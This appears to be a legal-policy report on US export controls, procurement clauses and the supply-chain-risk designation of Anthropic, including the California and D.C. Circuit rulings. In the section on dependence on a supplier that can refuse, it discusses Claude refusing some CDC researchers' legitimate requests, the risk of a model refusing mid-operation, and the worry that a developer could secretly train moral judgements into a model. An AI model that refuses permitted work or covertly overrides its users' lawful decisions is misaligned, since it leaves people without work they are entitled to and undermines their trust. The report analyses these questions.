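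The government's best reply is that access to Fable may be almost as valuable as its weights if a Chinese laboratory can copy much of the model's ability by asking it millions of questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections based on BIS's own rules. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of obtaining technology does not count as releasing it. BIS also excludes machine-readable object code from the deemed export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Under the current text of the rules, the objections seem stronger than the reply.

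The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the order through the exclusion for published software. This argument seems less convincing. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable as a service, but none could obtain a copy, so Anthropic had not published the model in the sense the regulations require.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither clearly supports the whole order. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This helps the government because Congress clearly expected BIS to act quickly on new inventions. But officials are supposed to identify these technologies through an interagency process with public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department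 had followed that process. Kessler's testimony a month later suggests that the department had not held an interagency review.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign national, including, for example, a nurse in Canada. A letter about specific countries or suspicious customers would have fit the rule better. The government could argue that online users can hide who they are, so a spy might pose as a Canadian, but a spy could just as easily pose as an American.

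Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left little for a judge to stop, and no published ruling appears to have decided whether Commerce had the power to issue the order.

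BIS claimed more power over remote access to advanced chips, though not to models, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

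WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the 2018 Act, since the bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. But the rule is weak evidence that BIS can control foreigners' use of models hosted in the United States. It applies to American chips that have been shipped to a data centre, and BIS has always claimed some control over how buyers use exported goods. When a foreigner uses a model on a server in Virginia, no chip or copy of the weights leaves the country. The Remote Access Security Act might cover such use, but it had not become law by mid-November.

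### Encryption and the right to publish code

Developers who object to a control on model weights will probably cite two lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In the first, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the State Department required him to get a licence before publishing the source code for Snuffle, his encryption method. The Commerce Department took over the rules while his case was pending.

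In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, 2–1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It treated the licensing system as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or prompt court review. The court withdrew the decision a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules on published source code in January 2000.

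Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but needed a licence for the electronic version. A district court sided with the government because it considered software mainly a tool. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts can consider what the code does when they weigh the government's national security interest in restricting it. The rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were valid.

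Hoefer writes that the debates after these lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. That is true of code a company keeps to itself, but the government largely gave way on source code that people wanted to publish.

Source code won protection because programmers read it. The Sixth Circuit compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though few other people can. Nobody reads weights this way, but scientists do exchange them to study how models work and to check each other's results. A university researcher who posts a small model with her paper could therefore make a respectable argument that the weights are part of what she is communicating. A developer that wants to send a commercial model to a data centre in Dubai would have difficulty making the same argument.

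Even if model weights are speech, a court might uphold export controls on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. The government would have a stronger case for controlling weights that help users attack power grids than the film studios had for protecting their DVDs.

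The 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling in Bernstein's case is useful to a developer mainly for its criticism of the licensing procedure. The panel was troubled by the kind of faults found in Lutnick's letter, which applied "until further notice", set no standard that Anthropic could meet and gave no deadline for a decision. Anthropic could raise the same objections if a court decided that the model's answers were speech. But foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, so Anthropic would have to rely on its own right to speak to them or on the rights of foreign nationals inside the United States.

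### How a border control can steer work at home

Export controls give officials leverage inside the United States mainly because developers run international businesses with international staff. Anthropic had to negotiate in June while its two newest products were offline, and it made a commitment on future releases that no statute required. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how much the company gave up. A commitment to work with the government on standards could mean holding regular meetings or waiting for approval before each launch.

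BIS could also attach conditions to a licence. For example, it might let a developer's foreign researchers keep working on a model if the company stored the weights on isolated computers, logged every attempt to copy them and allowed inspections. These would be ordinary export conditions because they reduce the risk that the technology will reach another country. Requiring the developer to drop its ban on the Pentagon using the model for autonomous weapons would be much harder to defend, since that has nothing to do with exports. The developer might still accept the requirement if refusing meant losing its foreign customers for several months.

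The threat also affects other companies. In July, a congressman asked whether officials could make the next developer come forward for the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. His answer supports critics who think the process is less voluntary than it looks. However, Kessler did not claim that BIS could require a review, and a developer that refused one could still challenge an is-informed letter by arguing that its service was not an export.

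Export controls may be most effective when they restrict whom a developer can employ on a project. Suppose BIS required a licence to release a certain training method to any foreign person. A developer with hundreds of researchers on work visas would have to rebuild its teams or wait for licences before continuing a training run, even if it never planned to sell the model abroad. Officials could thus slow the work considerably without ordering the company to stop. They would have a sounder legal basis than they had in June, because researchers who learn the method do receive technology.

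Export controls do not cover transactions among Americans. A developer exports nothing when it sells a model to an American hospital for use only by US citizens and green card holders, or when an all-American team trains a new model in Texas. In these regulations, an "in-country transfer" is one within a foreign country, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the term that meaning in its summary of Lutnick's letter. Axios, however, described the letter as covering domestic transfers.

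Developers could therefore protect their domestic business by checking users' nationality in advance, so that a similar letter would cut off only foreign customers. The checks would be awkward for business software, because a bank that builds a model into its internal tools would also have to know which employees and contractors use them. They would be fairly easy on the Pentagon's classified networks, where most users are already US citizens with clearances. Export controls can't help a secretary of defense obtain a model that its developer refuses to supply, because they can only keep the model from others.

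Foreign competitors limit what the government gains by keeping an American model from foreign users. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that American export law cannot withdraw. British and American government testers found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports those results and notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable and Mythos in June without warning. It advises such countries to keep open-weight models in reserve. If enough foreign customers do so, an American developer will have less foreign revenue to lose the next time BIS threatens to cut it off.

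## Procurement conditions and exclusion from federal contracts

The government normally buys access to AI models, and its contracts can set terms that no statute imposes on developers. If a developer refuses those terms, two statutes may let an agency exclude it from other companies' government work as well. The Department of Defense used both statutes against Anthropic in 2026. One court struck down one of the resulting exclusions, and a different court upheld the other.

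### What a contract can require

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of rules on competition, pricing and standard clauses. They must accept a seller's ordinary licence for commercial software if the licence is lawful and meets their needs. A developer's usage policy therefore normally comes with the model, and an agency that wants other terms has to negotiate them. An agency usually needs the seller's written agreement to change a commercial contract, but it can end one at its own convenience and pay for the work done so far.

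The Department of Defense can also sign an *other transaction* agreement, which falls outside most procurement law. Congress created this option mainly to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence contracts. The parties negotiate most of the terms, including who owns the results, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without another competition. OpenAI's June 2025 award, worth up to $200 million, was an other transaction agreement. A developer can negotiate unusual limits in such an agreement, but it has fewer standard protections if it negotiates badly.

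Either kind of agreement can direct a developer's work in several ways:

- *Use.* The contract states what the agency may do with the model, and whether the developer's usage policy applies.
- *Data rights.* It settles whether the developer may train on the agency's prompts, and who may reuse tools built with public money.
- *Security.* The agency can demand certified hosting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud approvals for unclassified work.
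- *Testing.* The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run the tests.
- *Behaviour.* The agency can specify how often a model may refuse a request, or forbid the developer to alter it without approval.

Officials could in principle use a contract to obtain any of the seven things they demand of developers, including a delayed release. Developers are protected because they can decline to sign.

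The Pentagon has often used Claude through a contractor's platform running on a third company's cloud, so the main contractor must include the government's clauses in its agreements with the other companies. Anthropic's partners also accepted the ban on lethal autonomous warfare in its usage policy when they built Claude into their products. A contractor that promised the Pentagon unrestricted use of the same product could not keep both promises.

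### The any-lawful-use memorandum

Hegseth tried to remove that conflict with his any-lawful-use order, part of an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The order covers "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it. Its 180-day deadline fell on 8 July. A developer with an existing commercial contract could refuse the change but would risk losing the business.

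The any-lawful-use clause matters because the law leaves many uses unrestricted. No federal statute generally bans autonomous weapons. The department's main limit on them is its own directive, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and which a secretary can rewrite. A developer that agrees to the clause accepts current and future rules as government lawyers interpret them. The department gets a single standard for all its suppliers, so its officers do not have to study a different usage policy for each model.

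OpenAI's stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons may be consistent with the memorandum. A contract that forbids only what the law already forbids does not restrict the department any further. It would do so if Congress or the department relaxed the underlying rule and the contract kept the old one.

### Civilian agencies

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs civilian agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid terms that would make it hard to change supplier. Under Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", agencies should also buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and their contracts should make a supplier that breaks this rule pay for removing its model. The order allows a developer to show compliance by disclosing documents such as its instructions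 to the model, and directs agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed going further with a draft clause that would have given agencies a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and made the main contractor answerable for its AI suppliers. A developer with a small civilian business might find it most practical to leave the government's catalogue.

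### Two exclusion statutes

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it needs separate legal authority to stop other contractors from using that supplier. Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The broader 41 U.S.C. 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

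| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of defense, or of a military department | Head of any executive agency |
| Products covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology and related products in federal purchases generally |
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert the system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product |
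| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, with the purchases covered |
| Notice to supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, though urgency can delay it |
| Court challenge | Federal district court | Court of appeals in Washington |

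Neither statute lets an agency ban all dealings with a company. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write software for a missile and also to answer questions about staff holidays. Section 3252 would let the Pentagon stop the first use if the missile's computers were a national security system. Section 4713 would let it restrict Claude in more of the products and services the maker supplies to the department. Neither section would normally cover the holiday questions, because they are not part of what the government buys. Even so, a contractor may find it cheaper to stop using the model for both than to prove that it keeps the two uses separate.

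### The designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon held talks by email from December 2025. After Amodei publicly refused, but before Hegseth's deadline had passed, Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

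OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon followed within hours. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety layer as "safety theater". The government cited the memo in court, but Judge Rita Lin found no sign that officials knew of it when they made the designation.

The paperwork followed the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated his four-page risk memorandum 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a contract.

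Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's order. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury removed them within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear weapons questions, issued stop-work orders. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products from all its systems, including those that were not national security systems.

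### The California rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the statutes go to different courts. The San Francisco lawsuit contested the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Judge Lin blocked all three on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire another developer by lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled in the other lawsuit.

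On 27 August Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her first ground was retaliation, which required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin treated these statements as direct evidence of motive.

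The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for about two years, and that in that time the department had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of checks. The record contained no discussion of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, since the government had damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for federal work. A response might have mattered, because Michael's memorandum made a claim that the government later stopped defending. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to deployed models. By August the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black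 box" model, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company.

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, and that section 3252 did not support a boycott by every defence contractor. Michael's memorandum did not mention any less intrusive measures that the department had considered. Lin also ruled that most of the civilian agencies had imposed a penalty that no law authorised, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

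### The appeal in Washington

The second lawsuit went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending. They weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government might still worry about an unpredictable model, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

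Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, but held that section 4713 requires no such motive.

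The wording of section 4713 partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "adversary", which suggests that it wanted wider coverage. But the section describes the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Readers often take a general phrase at the end of such a list to mean more acts of the same kind, and a published restriction in a contract has little in common with sabotage. Henderson thought that the statute required malicious intent, which seems the more natural reading, though "manipulate" can also describe well-intentioned acts.

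The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from largely the same record. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped to resolve them. The objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no complaint about the operation. On these facts, the incidents show that a commercial model can hinder a customer's work, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct the armed forces.

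The majority accepted that the department had skipped the notice section 4713 requires but treated the error as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. This finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk.

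### The position in December 2026

The section 4713 designation remains in force, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider measures, so contractors face a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced. According to Mondaq's summary, they have no general duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. However, the department had already asked some of them to certify that they did not use it.

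On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives a secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by 4 December.

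Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most petitions for full-court rehearing. But this petition is stronger than usual because the ruling conflicts with the California court's and is important for other contractors.

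### Dependence on a supplier that can refuse

The Pentagon's concern deserves more attention than Hegseth's announcement gave it. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will do the work. If it refuses partway through, people may die before anyone can replace it. A developer's sincere objection could stop the system just as sabotage could, which is why the majority in Washington thought malice irrelevant.

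Negotiation cannot fully remove this risk, because some of Claude's limits come from its training. Anthropic could drop a contractual ban on a task and still supply a model that does not readily perform it. The government told Lin that the company might secretly train its own moral judgements into a future version, regardless of the contract. Testing reduces that danger, but no test covers every situation a model will encounter in a war.

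Michael also objected to Anthropic's approach to exceptions. He said that in December 2025 its leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. A department that has to defend the country at all hours could reasonably refuse such an arrangement.

Other contractors make the problem bigger. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces a November interview in which Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The limits he described are wider than the two in dispute, perhaps because he had in mind the commercial usage policy, which is stricter than the department's and applies to many contractors. If an engineering company builds its design process around a tool that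 it isn't allowed to use for weapons, the Pentagon has good reason to find out early.

Thayer (2026) argues from principle in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company should not become essential to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

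These points make a good case for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for the exclusion. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end, written a clause allowing any lawful use into its next agreement, and required weapons contractors to use tools licensed for that purpose. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also notes that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels.

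The restrictions also gave Anthropic less control than the phrase "refuse a mission" suggests, because the company could only complain or sue after learning that an officer had broken the usage policy. The risk of hidden training is more serious, but it exists with every developer, including those that accept the clause. The government's own conduct also weakens its case. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

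### What exclusion costs a developer

Revenue from federal contracts gives the government little power over the largest developers. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul. It had also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. At that price, agencies are useful to a developer mainly as a reference for other customers.

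Anthropic's business with other companies is worth much more than its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

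Anthropic made these estimates to support its lawsuit and assumed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would take effect. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. The remaining designation should cost Anthropic less than the original measures, but nobody has published a reliable figure for the difference.

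Excluding Anthropic also burdens contractors. They may have used Claude to write code that is now part of a product, and their certification that they do not use it could be false if a subcontractor does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns of contract violations and interrupted services. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that the court's reasoning will extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. A smaller developer that sells mostly to defence contractors would find the threat of exclusion much harder to resist than Anthropic did.

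The designation did not make Anthropic give up its two restrictions. Its effect on other companies is harder to measure, because a company that quietly accepts a clause leaves no record of the terms it would otherwise have demanded. In a brief that Lin cited, 38 people who work in AI said the measures threatened open debate among the experts who best understand how the technology could be misused.

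### Contracts and speech outside them

The government may decide what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it bar doctors in a federally funded family planning programme from recommending abortion as part of that programme. But it may not use money to control what recipients say outside the work it funds, a limit known as the *unconstitutional conditions* doctrine. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed their beliefs outside the funded work.

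An any-lawful-use clause is probably permitted, because it covers the model that the government is buying. A rule that a model for civil servants must be politically neutral is probably permitted too, at least if the developer can meet it with a separate version. A clause would be much harder to defend if it required the developer to change its public chatbot, stop publishing research on the dangers of military AI, or drop its usage policy for private customers.

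The Constitution also protects contractors from punishment for what they have already said. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish collector in Kansas claimed that he lost his county contract because he criticised the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors much as it protects public employees. Courts balance the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's need to get its work done, and the government wins if it would have ended the contract anyway.

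Lin thought that this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. In her view, officials had gone far beyond ending a contract by telling private companies not to deal with one another and setting out to make an example of a critic. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) records that at the July hearing she considered how far the government's theory went. According to her ruling, the government's lawyer would not concede that the Constitution forbids ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

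Under both courts' reasoning, a developer's legal protection depends heavily on why officials acted. An official who gives a contractual reason and does not post about the dispute on social media will be much harder to challenge than Hegseth was. Developers often explain publicly why they refuse a use, so a judge will usually have to decide whether the government was responding to the refusal or to the speech.

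### The defence authorization bills

If Congress changes these rules, it will most likely do so through the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, which was still pending on 3 December 2026. Negotiators could still change or drop any provision on AI purchasing. Until Congress acts, both exclusion statutes stay as they are, and the any-lawful-use policy remains an instruction that a later secretary can withdraw.

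Congress could settle the main legal dispute with a short amendment to section 4713. If it replaced "any person" with "adversary", the designation of Anthropic would lose most of its legal support. Congress could instead add that a supplier's refusal of a contract term can count as a risk, and the Pentagon would no longer need the D.C. Circuit's broad reading. Congress could also decide itself whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing or the mass surveillance of Americans. If it banned both uses by statute, an any-lawful-use clause would no longer permit them.

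## Penalties, court review and seizure when a developer refuses

A developer commits no offence by declining a contract, even if the Pentagon then tries to exclude it, but defying a statutory order can be a crime. The fines are trivial for a large developer, but its executives could go to prison and it could lose the right to export. The government also has two little-known powers to take over the facilities of a company that refuses a military order.

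### What refusal costs

The table gives the maximum penalties in each statute. The Defense Production Act figures come from the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for Title I (50 U.S.C. 4513) and a matching provision on demands for information. The maximum civil penalty for export violations is the inflation-adjusted figure in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, current to August 2026.

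| Statute | Offence | Fine | Prison | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Wilfully defying an order or a demand for information | $10,000 | 1 year | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Wilfully disclosing an invention under a secrecy order, or filing abroad without a licence | $10,000 | 2 years | None, but the applicant can lose the patent |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country | $50,000 | 10 years | $100,000 per violation before inflation, only for Energy Department contractors that break its security rules |
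| Atomic Energy Act | The same, with intent to cause that harm or give that help | $100,000 | Life | As above |
| Export Control Reform Act | Wilfully breaking a rule, order or licence | $1 million | 20 years | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the smaller fines. It lets a court fine a company up to $200,000 for defying a rated order and up to $500,000 for breaking a secrecy order, or up to twice what the company gained or others lost.

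These sums would not deter a large developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $10,000 about every six seconds and $1 million in under 11 minutes. Civil penalties for exports add up faster because they apply to each violation. If BIS treated access by each of 1,000 foreign customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $374 million, or less than three days' revenue.

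Individuals face a more serious threat than the company because they could go to prison, although the company can often pay its executives' legal bills. Prosecutors would look first at whoever signed the refusal, but an engineer who knowingly gave a foreign user access to a restricted model could also be at risk. No AI executive appears to have faced such a charge, and a jury might sympathise with someone who had refused on principle, but few chief executives would want to take that chance.

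Losing the right to export could harm a developer much more than a fine would. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls (50 U.S.C. 4819), the Commerce Department can revoke a violator's licences and forbid it to export controlled items. After a criminal conviction, the department can ban the offender from exporting anything for up to ten years and extend the ban to affiliated companies. The qualifying offences include some forms of espionage and false statements, and the general federal offence of conspiracy. In theory, the department could therefore ban a company from exporting if its executives were convicted of conspiring to defy a rated order.

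Commerce normally must hold a hearing before imposing a civil penalty, but it can issue a temporary denial order without one, for up to 180 days at a time, to prevent an imminent violation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, a denial order bars a company from taking any part in transactions covered by the export regulations. Such an order against Anthropic could cut off its whole foreign business, not just the two models in Lutnick's June letter.

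The Defense Production Act relies more on court orders than on fines. If a developer refuses a rated order, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and under the U.S. Code an injunction "shall be granted without bond" once the government shows a violation. Judges still have some discretion, since the Supreme Court in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) read nearly identical words in a wartime price control law as leaving courts free to refuse an injunction. A developer that disobeyed an injunction would be in contempt, and a judge could impose large daily fines.

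After the act expires on 11 December, the government can still sue or prosecute a developer for refusing while the act was in force.

### Getting a case before a judge

A company usually challenges a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. How much of the act applies depends on which power the government used.

Title I orders are probably open to this kind of review. The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* section exempts Defense Production Act regulations from ordinary rulemaking procedures, but not from the chapter on judicial review. Until 1992, the section excluded everything done under the act from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress seems to have restored review deliberately. The developer would sue the official who carried out the order, because the president is not an "agency"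 whose actions courts can review this way.

The government could still argue that Congress left the decision to the president. Title I lets him require whatever he "deems necessary or appropriate", and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that similar words put the CIA director's dismissal of an employee beyond ordinary review, though the employee could still bring constitutional claims. A developer would do best to argue that the act never gave the president power to demand a retrained model, a question of law that does not depend on his judgement of need.

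The 1992 text also makes it harder to change the rules during a dispute. Commerce must allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final regulation under the act, though it can issue a temporary one first in urgent and compelling circumstances. A commerce secretary who wanted to remove every supplier's grounds for refusing rated orders would therefore have to do so publicly.

A developer has much less legal recourse against export controls. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts nearly all decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that an official acted entirely outside their legal powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). To defeat the June order with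 that argument, Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, not merely that it had misread a difficult statute.

A developer could also ignore the licence requirement and dispute its legality at a penalty hearing or criminal trial. Its arguments might be stronger there, but if it lost, it and its executives would face the full penalties.

Courts seldom review secrecy orders. Nestor attributes this partly to how few private inventors receive one. Apart from an appeal to the secretary of commerce, the act offers only a claim for compensation, so an inventor who wants to publish generally has to argue that the order is unconstitutional. For Restricted Data, the government must go to court to get an injunction, as it did against The Progressive. The developer therefore gets a hearing before it must stop, although a judge can issue a short emergency order while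 considering the case.

A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic lost there after winning its section 3252 case in a district court, so an official who can choose between the statutes has reason to prefer section 4713.

### Deference and speed

Courts defer to the government most on predictions about danger. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a dispute about a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that judges were traditionally reluctant to intrude on military and national security decisions unless Congress had told them to. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted the government's view that even training terrorist groups in peaceful methods could help them, although the case concerned speech. A developer that asks a judge to find its model harmless will usually be at a disadvantage, especially if the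 government's evidence is classified.

A developer has a better chance in court when it disputes what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency because the wording is ambiguous. That should help a developer argue that a rated order does not cover a retrained model, but it doesn't guarantee a win, as the D.C. Circuit's later ruling against Anthropic showed.

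Charlie Bullock, the lawyer quoted by Rozenshtein, expects a developer that receives a disputed Defense Production Act order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime. He expects it to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. The developer must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), where it let the Navy continue sonar training that environmental groups said harmed whales.

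Handing over weights or retraining a model is hard to undo, which helps a developer show irreparable harm, whereas losing some commercial capacity for a month is mostly a financial loss. A developer can expect to wait weeks for a considered ruling. Anthropic obtained its first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued. Commerce's June order lasted 18 days, so officials can sometimes get what they want from a restriction before a judge rules on it.

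### Who pays

A developer that fills a rated order receives its normal price, and the U.S. Code bars it from charging extra for the disruption. The government does not compensate customers whose orders are displaced. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the buyer's contract, and owed the buyer nothing.

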